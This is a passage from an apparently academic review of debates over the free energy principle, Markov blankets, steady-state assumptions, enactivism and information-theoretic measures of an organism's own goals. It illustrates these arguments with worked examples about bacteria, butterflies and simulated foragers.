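The noise terms in the three equations are independent and equally strong. If $b$ were a Markov blanket, then anyone who knew its present value would learn nothing more about $i$ from $e$. But for any given value of $b$, $i$ is on average 0.05 lower for each extra unit of $e$. When $e$ is high, $b$ has probably been rising, and $i$ is still responding to its earlier, lower value. In the earlier row of dominoes, the fourth screened off the fifth because a fallen domino stays down, so its present state shows what happened to it, whereas the present value of a fluctuating boundary does not show its past values.

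The leftover correlation disappears if $b$ pushes back on $e$, and $i$ on $b$, as strongly as they are pushed (provided the pushes are weak enough for the system to settle). But the system then behaves like beads on springs in a warm liquid, with no overall direction to its activity. Aguilera and colleagues found the same trade-off more generally. The blanket and the restrictions on circulating flow hold together only for a narrow range of settings, and suitable systems lack the asymmetries between perception and action that are normal in living things. (They also found fault with a step that ignores a system's history of interactions.)

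This makes it harder to explain agency with the principle. Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to be the source of its interaction with the environment, but the linear systems that fit the principle best are those in which neither system nor environment drives the other more. The asymmetry they required is not quite the one these systems lack, however, because their agent changes how it is coupled to its environment, and no linear system with fixed connections can do that. The result therefore removes any assurance that the principle covers agents, without proving that it doesn't.

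Conor Heins and Da Costa accepted that limited connections do not guarantee a blanket. In a 2022 comment they worked out exactly when limited connections do produce one in systems with bell-shaped probability distributions, and showed that under certain conditions blankets become more likely as the number of variables grows. Organisms have many variables, so this makes it more plausible that they have blankets, but somebody would still have to check that a given organism meets the conditions.

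*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston and colleagues, 2023) restates the principle in terms of whole paths through time. This deals with the example above, because anyone who knew the entire history of $b$ would learn nothing more about $i$ from $e$. The paper also distinguishes "strange" particles, whose internal states are not directly affected by their own actions and so have to infer them. Kirchhoff and Froese could not find such a distinction within the theory in 2017. It resembles the sailor's problem of telling her own movements from the boat's, but it still does not mention self-maintenance.

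In 2025 Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead published an algorithm that finds blankets in data by letting elements join and leave them over time. It successfully labelled a simulated cell and a burning fuse, among other things. If a burning fuse has a blanket that moves along with it, it is hard to see why a candle flame should not have one too, and Friston's reason for excluding flames no longer works.

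### Beliefs that cannot be false

Mel Andrews, in *The Math is not the Territory* (2021), argued that people read too much into the free energy principle, which is a modelling framework. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston replied in *The map-territory fallacy fallacy* (2022) that the principle is a model of things that look as if they model their surroundings, so scientists can speak of a system's model without confusing their own map with the territory. Their reply is consistent, but it leaves open whether the system's model is about anything.

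Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?*, had already tried to answer that. They consider two views that do not claim that brains literally contain representations. On the philosopher Frances Egan's deflationary view, a theory of vision explains what the brain does by specifying the mathematical function it computes. Saying that a state represents an edge or a face is an "intentional gloss", which helps scientists connect the mathematics with what the animal does. On the fictionalist view, representations are useful fictions, like the ideal gas of physics.

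Ramstead and colleagues combine the two in an "organism-centred" account, in which the organism itself uses the model as a fiction. The hidden causes in the model are categories by which the organism sorts what it senses, and they need not exist. An internal state is more than a physical state because two measures of distance apply to it. Suppose the governor's arms rise from 3 to 4. They move one unit, and the belief they encode changes from "about 3 rpm too fast" to "about 4 rpm too fast". The two beliefs differ by 0.5 nats if each has a standard deviation of 1 rpm, but by only 0.005 nats if the standard deviation is 10 rpm. According to Ramstead and colleagues, the phrase "as if" refers to this double description, in terms of physical movement and changing belief.

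In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston also applies the phrase "as if" to people, who minimise complexity in such a way that it "looks as if" they were making simplifying approximations. So the phrase does not by itself distinguish a person from a clock.

Ramstead and colleagues identify the generative model with the actual probabilities of the steady state, so the observer can't choose it. How often the engine runs fast therefore determines which of the governor's two descriptions is right. But then we could change what the arms "believe" by moving the governor to a mill with more variable loads, without altering the governor. Accounts based on correlation faced the same problem with the fucose tube.

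Ramstead and colleagues claim that their account explains aboutness, and in one way it does so better than most. If the hidden causes need not exist, an organism can be directed at something that is not there, as a child can be afraid of a ghost. But they say that the "beliefs" in their account, unlike ordinary beliefs, have no truth conditions. If content requires correctness conditions, these states have no content, and the account is closer to Hutto and Myin's contentless directedness than the paper's title suggests.

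They acknowledge that misrepresentation is unresolved and suggest that high free energy could be a sign of it, because it means a hypothesis explains the data badly. But the cell in the fucose tube had low free energy while it was wrong about its surroundings, so this measure misses false hypotheses that fit the evidence.

### From as-if to real representation

In *Examining the Continuity between Life and Mind*, Wiese and Friston (2021) say that all living systems can be described as if they had representational states, a property they call "as-if representationality". They grant that the free energy principle does not entail that anything really computes or represents. But they argue that real representation can be grounded in the as-if kind, which would allow the same concepts to explain both bacteria and people.

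They combine the as-if description with the mechanistic account of computation, on which a physical system really computes if it has parts whose function is to process certain variables according to a rule. An organism therefore really computes if it has parts that carry out the inference in the as-if description. Its states then have mathematical content in Egan's sense, which also gives them content about the world when the organism is in its normal environment.

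The addition about mechanisms is an improvement because it requires parts that carry out the inference, and biologists can look for them. No part of the simplified governor carries the difference between the speed and the estimate, so two sets of beliefs fit it equally well. If separate groups of neurons carry predictions and errors, as many predictive processing models propose, the brain's structure rules out some of the sets of beliefs that would otherwise fit it.

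But the account also relies on functions, which the as-if description does not supply. One referee, in a report published with the paper, saw nothing strange in saying that a Watt governor computes, because its purpose is to measure the engine's speed and adjust it. The referee added that this function derives from the people who use the governor. A cell's functions would have to come from selection or self-maintenance, and both explanations predate the free-energy account.

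Correctness is harder to explain. In a footnote, Wiese and Friston suggest that an organism's viability conditions are the accuracy conditions of at least some of its representations. Those representations would be accurate to the extent that they keep the organism in states and surroundings that favour its survival. The referee objected that this needed a proper defence, because radical enactivists deny that biological norms have anything to do with norms of content.

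Viability and accuracy seem to be different standards. Suppose a fox causes one in 50 of the rustles a rabbit hears, running away uses 1 unit of energy, and ignoring a fox does harm equivalent to losing 1,000 units. Ignoring a rustle then loses the rabbit 20 units on average, so it does best to run every time. If its alarm means "fox", the alarm is false 49 times out of 50, but it is fine by the standard of viability because running every time keeps the rabbit alive.

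Wiese and Friston could answer that the alarm means "there is a 2 per cent chance of a fox", which is accurate, and that the rabbit runs because being eaten would be so bad for it. This reading is sensible, but it makes the alarm's accuracy depend on how often foxes cause rustles. The rabbit's survival then explains why it runs but no longer determines what the alarm means.

The other referee objected that mathematical content may have the wrong format. A plant's internal clock tracks time in a continuous, map-like way, while a belief that it is noon has parts that one can recombine into other beliefs. If the formats differ in this way, translating mathematical content into cognitive content would lose or add something. This matters less for bacteria than for people, but the aim was to explain both with the same concepts.

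In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski propose a stricter standard for real representation. They argue that misrepresentation is necessary for learning from mistakes and explains certain failures of action. They conclude that agents that can fail in this way must have internal states that carry content and have causal effects. The governor does not meet this standard because it never changes how it responds. Nor does *E. coli* in the case of fucose, which it never learns to ignore.

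The simulated bacterium of Tschantz and colleagues comes much closer than the governor to making inferences of its own. It tumbled on the spot because of a false assumption, which it corrected after trying a run. The programmers decided what its variables stood for, so its content may be derived. Still, the error explains the bacterium's behaviour in a way that no error explains the governor's, and the bacterium has no metabolism and nothing to maintain.

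## Whether staying alive is a steady state

Friston's 2013 derivation treats a living thing as a system whose states keep the same probabilities over time. On this account, staying alive means continuing to occupy the states that are likely for one's kind. A monarch caterpillar lives on milkweed leaves for about two weeks. It then hangs from a twig, sheds its skin, breaks down much of its body inside a pupa, and emerges as a butterfly that flies, drinks nectar and has no working jaws. It stays alive throughout, but many of the states that were likely for it as a caterpillar are no longer likely.

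In 2022 Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argued that changes like these put the free energy principle at odds with enactivism. They call a contradiction between two theories a challenge if further work might remove it without changing basic assumptions, and an incompatibility if one of the theories would have to give up something basic. They think Markov blankets pose a challenge and the steady state an incompatibility. They don't claim to have proved that the two theories can never be reconciled, because a future version of the principle might start from different assumptions.

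### Persisting and producing

Part of their case is that Friston and his colleagues misread autopoiesis as a kind of persistence. The misreading has some basis in the original text, since Maturana and Varela did describe a cell as a homeostat that holds its own organisation constant. But a feedback loop can correct a body that is slightly too warm, whereas a cell can't be slightly non-autopoietic, so a loop would have no error to correct. In Friston's equations, the pattern of values that the variables take stays steady. That pattern belongs to a system's structure, which keeps changing in a living cell while the organisation stays the same.

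Friston assumes from the start that the Markov blanket exists, so nothing in his equations has to produce it. Once the system reaches its steady state, the blanket persists.

Di Paolo and colleagues noticed that Ashby had made a similar argument in 1962. Ashby imagined letting a large system with unchanging laws run until it settles, then dividing what remains into two parts and calling one the organism and the other its environment. He argued that the "organism" will turn out to be "peculiarly able to survive" whatever its environment does to it. This is true, but only because anything that could not survive has already disappeared. The same reasoning applies to a pebble on a beach, and it would also apply if Ashby had divided the system somewhere else.

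### What gets past the membrane

Operational closure concerns which processes keep which others going, while a Markov blanket is a statistical relation between variables. Ramstead and colleagues had called it "fairly straightforward" to express operational closure in terms of Markov blankets, but Di Paolo and colleagues reply that it is far from straightforward.

A cell's membrane is part of the closed network, not its edge. Other parts of the network also keep the cell distinct from its surroundings, and some work deep inside it. Many bacteria, for example, have a defence called CRISPR, which cuts up the DNA of viruses that have already got in.

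Another reason is that much of what affects an organism does not pass through its surface in an orderly way. An X-ray can break a bacterium's DNA without changing the membrane, and the cell can only repair the damage afterwards. Bacteria also take in loops of DNA from one another. Even an influence that comes in by the usual route may do more than give the organism information. For example, an animal has to drink water to end its thirst, not just learn where the water is.

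A defender of blankets could count whatever the X-ray hits as a sensory state. That might restore the independence of inside and outside, but part of the DNA would then belong to the blanket, and the blanket would no longer match the boundary the cell makes for itself. Di Paolo and colleagues call this a challenge rather than an incompatibility because the answer depends so much on what one counts as internal.

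### An average day in the life of a butterfly

Their main objection is that a system in a steady state does not undergo historical change, by which they mean a change in what a system can do rather than a move from one of its possible states to another. Such a change can alter the strength of a connection, remove a constraint or add a variable. They find it in embryos, in metamorphosis and in people who learn a craft. If something knocks a steady-state system away from its usual distribution of states, it drifts back, and eventually nothing about it shows what happened.

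Suppose a monarch butterfly lives for 14 days as a caterpillar, 10 as a pupa and 26 as an adult. It then has working wings for 52 per cent of its life. If we treat shares of time as probabilities, as the assumption of ergodicity allows, having wings carries a surprise of $-\ln 0.52$, or 0.65 nats, and lacking them carries 0.73. These figures are the same for every day of its life, so even on the fifth day, when the monarch is still a caterpillar, having wings would count as slightly less surprising than lacking them. The averages leave out the fact that the stages come in a fixed order and never return.

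Clark suggested in 2017 treating the whole life cycle as the insect's way of minimising free energy, though he noted that this strains the assumption of a steady state. The cycle does repeat over many generations, and the share of monarchs at each stage, averaged over the year, might stay the same for centuries. But then the lineage is in a steady state rather than the individual, since each butterfly goes through the cycle only once. The same problem arose for the organisational account with the salmon. In both cases, we find a lasting pattern by looking beyond the individual whose purposes were in question.

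Di Paolo and colleagues add that a lifelong steady state would make everything a person does statistically routine. But someone who learns to drive at 40 is not returning to an activity that was always due a certain share of her time. They also consider a looser proposal, on which an organism passes through a series of temporary steady states that are not fixed in advance. This leaves out what happens between those states, when free energy might not fall at all and when, enactivists think, adaptivity happens.

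They go further and claim that adaptivity, as Di Paolo defined it in 2005, contradicts the steady state by definition. They say an organism that turns back from the limit of its viability must change the conditions under which it was approaching that limit. This seems too strong. The bacterium in the earlier example of adaptivity swam to a richer patch when its energy store was low and falling. If we add its position and swimming to the list of variables, one fixed set of rules covers the whole episode. The bacterium could also repeat such episodes forever, with its store low for a constant share of the time.

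The objection is stronger when the list of variables itself has to change. Even the monarch is an imperfect example of this. Its life is not a steady state, but an entomologist who has seen other monarchs can list wing length from the start and set it to zero for the caterpillar.

### Wandering without settling

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese replied in *The Problem of Meaning*, agreeing that adaptivity happens in transitions but denying that the free energy principle rules transitions out. The principle covers both pendulums and organisms, and they suggest that the lack of history may be a feature of pendulums in particular.

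An organism that chooses actions by expected free energy must sometimes explore by trying things whose results it cannot predict, which raises its free energy for a while. They argue that the organism needs *metastable* dynamics to balance this exploration against pursuing what it prefers. The parts of a metastable system tend both to act independently and to coordinate, and neither tendency dominates. The system therefore moves from one pattern to another without a push from outside. On average it keeps revisiting its attracting states, but it never settles in one. They suggest that obsessive-compulsive disorder shows what happens when metastability weakens and a person gets trapped in a cycle of behaviour.

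Metastability answers the worry that anything that minimises free energy must end up stuck. It is less clear that metastability gives a system a history. Suppose a bead sits in a dish with two hollows, and jostling knocks it from one to the other once every ten minutes on average. If it starts in the left hollow, the chance of finding it there is 68 per cent after five minutes and 50.1 per cent after half an hour. The bead never settles, yet where it started soon makes no difference. Metastable systems are more complicated and don't depend on jostling, but they too can wander for ever over a landscape that stays the same.

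Learning is better evidence for their view because, as they point out, any system that learns a model changes internally. The bacteria simulated by Tschantz and colleagues had a history in this sense, since one that ignored information might never learn to run if it started with a bad assumption. So active inference can model dependence on the past. But the simulation doesn't rely on Friston's steady-state derivation, so its success isn't evidence that the derivation applies to things that learn. The bacteria's two possible actions, running and tumbling, also stayed the same throughout.

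Giving the model more temporal depth would not remove that limit. Di Paolo and colleagues use the example of an infant who goes from crawling to walking. A model with several time scales can track the sequence of muscle movements in crawling and learn the new sequence after the infant has begun to walk, but it doesn't produce the change from crawling to walking.

Kiverstein and colleagues also accuse their critics of a "literalist fallacy", the mistake of expecting a real system to have every property of the model. They regard the blanket and the steady state as deliberate simplifications, which a real organism can violate for a time while still conforming to them on average in the long run. While these fluctuations accumulate, the organism's inside and outside may depend on each other despite the blanket. They think this could allow for memory, and for the asymmetry between agent and environment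 that Aguilera and colleagues could not find in simple systems.

Simplifications are normal in science, and the reply does weaken the charge of incompatibility. But an engineer who ignores air resistance knows that this works for a falling hammer and not for a feather. Di Paolo and colleagues had asked for the same kind of knowledge about when the principle's simplifications hold. They compared the principle to a flat-Earth theory, which might work well enough over short distances but gives no way to work out how short. Long-run behavior is also a poor guide to a butterfly that lives for 50 days.

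Kiverstein and colleagues admit that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the models of metastable systems that their argument needs. Their closing list of open questions includes whether such models can be built.

### Probabilities for whole lives

A later version of the principle is supposed to do without the steady state. It assigns probabilities to whole paths through time instead of single states. If $f(x,t)$ is the lawful part of a system's motion and $\Gamma$ is the strength of the fluctuations, the probability of a path is roughly

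$$p(\text{path}) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{4\Gamma}\int \left(\frac{dx}{dt} - f(x,t)\right)^2 dt\right)$$

The integral adds up how far the actual motion departs from the lawful motion. The most probable path is the one with no departure, which physicists call a path of least action. The formula does not require the system ever to return to where it was.

A caterpillar's growth is better described by the path its mass takes over time than by a steady state. A monarch caterpillar increases its mass about 2,000 times in two weeks, so the logarithm of its mass rises by about 0.54 a day. During this growth, its mass has no steady distribution. Suppose the daily rise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A caterpillar that gains nothing for a day looks stable because its mass stays the same, but this path is 14.6 nats more surprising than a day of average growth.

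Bogotá, in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, uses the path version to defend the view that the two theories are compatible. He says Di Paolo and colleagues criticised only the version based on states, and he concedes that treating the whole life of a metamorphic insect as a single steady state is an oversimplification of doubtful use. In the path version, he argues, an organism can show "Red Queen dynamics", which means it changes constantly while keeping its structure.

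The path version answers the objection about development, but Red Queen dynamics answer it less well. Bogotá describes them as a tendency towards a strange attractor, a region in which a chaotic system keeps moving without ever repeating itself. Such a system can obey the same equations for ever, and the share of time it spends in each part of the region can stay constant. It therefore has no history in the sense that Di Paolo and colleagues meant.

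A worse problem is that the formula describes dying as readily as living. Parasitic flies lay their eggs on some monarch caterpillars, and the maggots eat the caterpillars from the inside. For such a caterpillar, the most probable path leads to death, and recovery would be very surprising. The version based on states did not have this problem, at least in theory, because the likely states were those of a living animal. Bogotá himself says that the steady state is what allows the principle to capture the purposive side of an organism's behaviour. So the path version can account for growth, but it loses the reason for thinking that an organism's goals are the things it finds unsurprising. One could calculate the probabilities from only the lives that go well, but one would first need to know which lives those are.

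Bogotá offers another way to keep the steady state. An organism may tend towards a set of ideal states but never reach them, because the weather and other conditions keep interfering. Someone who survives a heat wave by finding shade has reached a better condition, but not an ideal one. This account allows for continual adjustment, but it treats the ideal as fixed, even though an organism's needs can change during its life. A butterfly would starve in the conditions that were ideal for it as a caterpillar.

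### Three kinds of boundary

Bogotá partly agrees with the critics about Markov blankets. He distinguishes three boundaries that researchers often conflate. A structural boundary is a physical thing, such as a membrane. An operational boundary separates the processes that belong to a closed network from those that do not. A Markov blanket is a statistical boundary that exists only in a model. He advises modellers to find the operational boundary first and then draw the blanket to represent it. His toy example is the single-celled organism *Euglena*, whose outer surface is the sensory state and whose flagellum, a whip-like tail, is the active state.

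This removes the confusion between blankets and membranes and puts the two theories in a sensible order. Enactivism identifies the organism, and the free energy principle then describes what it does. On Bogotá's view, an organism literally makes sense of its world but only behaves *as if* it performed active inference.

But he also writes that the independence of inside and outside is not a property of the world, which is only half right. A modeller chooses the variables, but she then has to measure whether the blanket makes the others independent. *Euglena* is an awkward case because most species have chloroplasts, which absorb light inside the cell. Light can reach them without changing the cell's surface, so the surface cannot screen them off from the sun. The modeller would have to examine the cell to learn that she must count the chloroplasts as sensory too.

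Bogotá also tries to determine whether sense-making has content. He argues that a state can misrepresent something only if it can go on guiding behaviour when that thing is absent. Tree rings can't misrepresent a tree's age because they don't vary independently of it. He thinks sense-making can't be separated from the world either, so it has norms of viability but no norms of truth, and is contentful only in a broad sense. The response of *E. coli* to galactose is a problem for this argument, because fucose can trigger it when there is no galactose in the water. By Bogotá's test, that response could misrepresent.

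### An organism that would fall apart anyway

Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) rejects the idea that survival is a kind of stability. According to Penguin Random House's page for the book, she argues against the claim that a living system must keep exhibiting "the same 'most likely' pattern of activity over time" to survive. New Books Network's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"* places this claim in the cybernetic tradition, which explains purpose as feedback that keeps a system stable against outside disturbances. Nave thinks such explanations are inadequate for organisms because organisms are inherently unstable. A bacterium, unlike a thermostat, would fall apart even if nothing outside disturbed it.

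In a 2022 commentary that *The Problem of Meaning* quotes, she had already called organisms "intrinsically unstable structures - stabilized only via their own ceaseless activity".

A pendulum helps show why this matters for the mathematics. With a string one metre long, a small swing takes 2.0 seconds there and back. This calculation assumes that the string stays intact. Guénin--Carlut (2026), in *A Tale of Two Principles*, considers what happens if friction gradually damages the string. The old law of motion then omits the damage, which will soon matter most. If the string would fray through within an hour unless the swinging kept respinning it, the usual formula would still predict each swing, but it would not explain how the pendulum comes to exist. In Nave's account, an organism is like this self-maintaining pendulum throughout. Guénin--Carlut similarly summarises her objection as being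 that the principle does not account for the thermodynamic processes that build the regularities it describes.

If this is right, a theory of purpose should not start from stability. A pebble maintains its most likely pattern of activity better than any animal, without effort. An organism has to act to have any pattern at all, and sometimes it survives by abandoning that pattern, as the caterpillar does when it stops eating.

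Nave's commentary also argued that a modeller cannot place the blanket without already knowing how the organism is organised, because the organism's matter turns over constantly. Friston had acknowledged in 2019 that structures in constant material flux are an unsolved problem for his assumption of an attracting set. Kiverstein and colleagues answered that Nave's description of organisms fits their idea of autonomy perfectly. Even if it does, that doesn't explain how to find the blanket, and Bogotá concedes her point by advising modellers to identify the operational boundary first. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm is a better answer than either, because it finds moving blankets without prior information about how the thing is organised. But it also found one in a burning fuse, so it picks out things that hold together for a while, whether or not they make themselves.

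Colombo, who reviewed Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025), also doubted the steady-state assumption. In 2021, he and Patricia Palacios argued that it is problematic in biology because an organism's dynamics can change so radically that it acquires an entirely new set of states to tend towards.

### Closure instead of stability

In Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, Nave recommends constraint closure in place of the free energy principle. Constraint closure, an idea that Montévil and Mossio made precise, means that the structures that channel an organism's energy and matter maintain one another. On this view, the parts' dependence on one another stays the same while the organism's matter and behaviour change, even if the parts themselves are different.

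Constraint closure also gives a different reason why something is good for an organism. On the steady-state view, a condition is good because it is likely. Many bacteria in soil and seawater are short of food most of the time, so hunger would count as good for them. If constraint closure is right, they still need food, because their enzymes and membranes don't last without it. This is a clear advantage over any account that bases an organism's goals on what usually happens to it.

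Closure can ground intentionality in a limited way. We can say that a cell's activity is directed at sugar because the cell's constraints depend on sugar and its activity tends to secure some. That accounts for needs but does not provide correctness conditions. Closure explains why fucose is of no use to *E. coli*, but it does not determine whether the receptor's signal is false or merely unhelpful. The critic who asked Mossio and Bich why mutual dependence should amount to a goal can ask Nave the same question.

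*What Drives the Brain?*, by Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), treats disorganisation as both useful and dangerous. They propose that a living system balances organisation and disorganisation, and that losing some organisation allows it to reorganise in ways that are "unprestatable", meaning that nobody could have stated them in advance. A pupa similarly loses most of the caterpillar's muscles before it forms a butterfly's, although biologists can predict that change.

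A population of *E. coli* in Richard Lenski's laboratory comes closer to what they mean. Its medium had always contained citrate, which the cells could not use in the presence of oxygen. After more than 30,000 generations, some cells evolved the ability to use it as food. A model of the population then had to include citrate as a variable, which had been unnecessary for about fifteen years. A careful biologist might have included it from the start because it was in the flask, but she would also have had to include everything else that bacteria might one day evolve to eat.

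### Where the variables come from

Guénin--Carlut accepts much of this criticism and tries to save the free energy principle by dividing its role in two. The argument draws on Rosen, the theoretical biologist who thought that no computer could simulate an organism. In earlier work on measurement, Rosen noted that any way of observing a system distinguishes some of its states and lumps others together. For example, a scale gives the same reading for two balls of the same weight. If the balls roll about on their own, a model that includes only their weight may predict their motion perfectly. But if one of them carries an electric charge and someone brings a charged rod near, the balls will move differently. The model now needs a variable for charge, although the balls themselves haven't changed.

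Rosen concluded that a list of variables works only for a certain range of interactions. Organisms keep entering new interactions, so a single list may not work for an organism's whole life.

This helps answer an obvious objection to the argument from history. Physics presumably applies to butterflies, and a list of every particle in a meadow could stay much the same while a caterpillar pupates. Rosen could accept that, but the list doesn't identify the caterpillar. A theory of the insect's purposes has to use variables that describe the insect, such as how fast it chews or how far it can fly, and those variables appear and disappear as it develops.

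According to Guénin--Carlut, Friston's classical principle describes what a system does within a given space of variables, and a second, relational principle describes how that space comes about. Guénin--Carlut takes the mathematics for the second from a quantum formulation by Chris Fields, Friston and colleagues. Observation is a physical process that uses energy, so no organism can register everything, and what it does register depends on how it engages with its surroundings. The organism therefore partly produces the variables by which it regulates itself, which Guénin--Carlut calls contextuality.

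The classical principle describes what an organism does while its constraints hold, so it would apply to a monarch caterpillar feeding. The relational principle describes how the organism rebuilds those constraints, so it would apply to the pupa.

The division falls where Di Paolo and colleagues thought the classical principle stopped applying. It is also a considerable concession by Guénin--Carlut, who was earlier among those claiming that the free energy principle captures the core of autopoiesis, and now allows that the classical dynamics may not be enough to describe life. The case for the relational half is formal and philosophical so far. It would be much stronger if someone used the relational half to work out how a particular cell replaces one set of constraints with another.

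Guénin--Carlut still thinks the classical principle may explain how intentionality arises from bare dynamics, but defines intentionality as the functional orientation of a system's activity towards the world. Intentionality in this sense is closer to having a goal than to having content. *E. coli* has it when it swims towards higher concentrations of fucose, whether or not anything in the cell is mistaken.

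## Formal tests for a system's own goals, 2017 to 2026

So far, people have relied on argument to decide whether a bacterium's swimming is directed at sugar. From about 2017, several researchers proposed calculations that might help settle such questions, at least in simple models. Some measure how much a system's survival depends on what it registers about its surroundings. Others leave out survival and test only whether beliefs and goals describe the system's behaviour well.

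### Scrambling a memory

Claude Shannon's information theory measures correlation, such as the correlation between a tree's rings and its age. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) call this syntactic information. They define semantic information as the part of this information that a system needs to continue existing.

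They find that part by comparing what actually happens with what would happen if someone scrambled the correlations between the system and its environment. For example, a bird that has hidden food for the winter remembers where it is. If we moved each bird to another bird's forest, the birds would be as healthy as before, but their memories would be useless and more of them would die within the year. Swapping rocks between fields would not make the rocks crumble any faster.

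Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability as low entropy at a chosen later time. A system with $2^n$ equally likely states has an entropy of $n$ bits. By an estimate they cite, only about one in $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium, so a system with very high entropy is almost certainly dead.

Suppose food is equally likely to be on an agent's left or right, and the agent has time to search only one side. It has two bits of memory, one recording where the food is and the other recording whether a distant pebble is black or white. If the agent eats, it lives and is equally likely to be in any of four states, so its entropy is 2 bits. If it starves, its remains are equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states, so their entropy is 10 bits.

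With its memory intact, the agent always eats. Now give each agent the memory of another agent chosen at random. Half of them search the wrong side and starve. The entropy is 1 bit for the uncertainty about whether the agent is alive, plus the average entropy of the living and the dead:

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 = 7$$

Entropy has risen from 2 bits to 7, so the correlations contributed 5 bits of viability. Scrambling only the record of the food removes all 5 bits, but viability doesn't change if only the record of the pebble is scrambled. The agent therefore stores 2 bits of information, of which 1 is semantic.

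Kolchinsky and Wolpert's model has five possible places for the food, in a row, with the agent in the middle. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which takes 2.32 bits. But it can eat anything within one step of itself, so it gains nothing by distinguishing the three middle places, and only 1.37 of the bits are semantic.

This seems to provide a reason to exclude the candle flame, which earlier accounts had trouble doing. A flame would burn just as well on another candle, so its correlations with its surroundings do little to keep it going. Thermostats swapped between houses would last just as long. But bacteria that follow gradients to food would do much worse if we scrambled what they sense.

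A homing torpedo is a harder case. If its information about the target were scrambled, it would usually miss and stay intact, so the calculation gives that information a negative value. Knowing the way to its home river doesn't lengthen a salmon's life either. The calculation can detect information that serves self-preservation, but it treats information that serves any other goal as worthless or harmful.

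### Harmful information and false information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that their theory allows for misrepresentation, which they identify with information of negative value. They mention a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. But the mutant's signal tracks the food perfectly. The error is in how the mutant acts on the signal, as when Anscombe's detective accurately lists the purchases of a shopper who has bought the wrong things.

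Another of their quantities comes closer to measuring error. It scores each pairing of memory and food location by the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If the agent's memory of the food is right nine times out of ten, a right memory scores 0.85 bits and a wrong one scores −2.32 bits. The score therefore identifies a single bad memory, even though memories of that kind usually help.

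But these scores depend on which surroundings we include. If *E. coli* lives in a tube that contains only fucose, following the gradient does not help it survive. It then has no semantic information about the gradient, so it cannot be wrong about it. If we average over many tubes, most of which contain galactose, the response to fucose becomes a rare mistake. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid appealing to evolutionary history, so they cannot use it to say which tubes are normal.

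### Foragers with bad sensors

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tested the idea on simulated foragers. Each forager moves at constant speed, burning fuel, across a plane where items of food appear and decay at random. It notices food within a distance $R$, heads towards it, and eats whatever comes within a shorter distance $r$. They measured viability as expected lifetime and scrambled the forager's information by making it misjudge the direction of food. They simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels.

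Small errors hardly shortened the foragers' lives, but beyond a certain level of noise their lifetimes fell steeply. The threshold comes from geometry. Suppose a forager can notice food at twice the distance at which it can eat. It may then set off up to 30 degrees to either side of the right direction and still pass close enough. That is a sixth of a full circle, and picking out a sixth of a circle takes $\log_2 6$, or 2.6 bits. Further precision only shortens the journey a little. In general the threshold is

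$$\log_2 \frac{\pi}{\arcsin(r/R)}$$

bits for each item of food, which does not depend on the forager's speed or metabolism. It was also the same for four different ways of searching when no food was in range. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a simulated bacterium that follows a chemical gradient. Moderate reductions in its ability to sense barely lowered its viability, while larger ones lowered it a great deal.

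The foragers also show a limit of the method. A forager that moves fast enough through rich surroundings will run into enough food to survive almost indefinitely, even if its sensor were useless. It then has no semantic information, although it turns towards food exactly as it would where food is scarce. If the turning has a goal in poor surroundings, it presumably has the same goal in rich ones. Semantic information measures how much a system needs to know to survive, which may be nothing even when the system clearly has a goal.

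### What the observer chooses

Sowinski and colleagues describe their foragers' viability as coming from within, unlike a goal that an engineer assigns. Kolchinsky and Wolpert had conceded that the scientist chooses the measure of viability, the system's boundary, the timing of the measurement and the range of starting conditions. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024), which develops a related measure, also requires whoever does the calculation to make such choices first.

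Timing is the simplest case. Scrambling makes no difference if we check on the agents in the worked example before any has starved or after all have died of old age. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) applies the method to a model of drug delivery and calls the result "strictly dependent" on the chosen time.

The use of entropy matters too. Suppose starved agents froze into a single fixed state instead of falling apart. The entropy after scrambling would be

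$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 = 2$$

which is what it was before. Half the agents would have died at no cost in viability.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the choice of boundary with the artificial pancreas, a device that measures a person's blood sugar and delivers insulin. If the system is only the person, the device is part of the environment, which then has information about the system that keeps the system alive. If the system includes the device, the same information is internal. The information in Otto's notebook would likewise be external or internal depending on whether the system includes the notebook.

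The choice of starting conditions can even reverse the result. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example, a hurricane has little semantic information because they move it only to other warm seas. If we count a hurricane's position as part of its state and let the layout of warm and cold water vary, hurricanes will mostly be over warm water. Scrambling that relationship will put some of them over cold water, where they weaken, so the hurricane now has semantic information. A similar change would give some to the candle flame, since flames occur on wicks. It may help to count only the information a system acquires over time, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure separately as observed semantic information, because a bacterium keeps checking its direction against the gradient while a flame does nothing similar to find its wick.

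Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that a viability function, unlike an ordinary goal, applies to anything from a rock to a galaxy, and that almost every goal requires staying in existence. They also suggest searching for the boundaries, times and starting conditions at which information matters most, so that the calculation finds agents without anyone specifying them in advance. That would make the choices less arbitrary, but the most important choice, to count staying in a low-entropy state as doing well, would remain. The calculation can identify the information a bacterium needs if survival is its goal, although the claim that survival is its goal still depends on the arguments of Jonas and the enactivists.

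*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) proposes disturbing one side of a boundary and measuring how reliably the other side responds, because the two sides can be correlated merely through a common cause. The paper leaves viability for an extension that would need further observations.

### Reading beliefs off a mechanism

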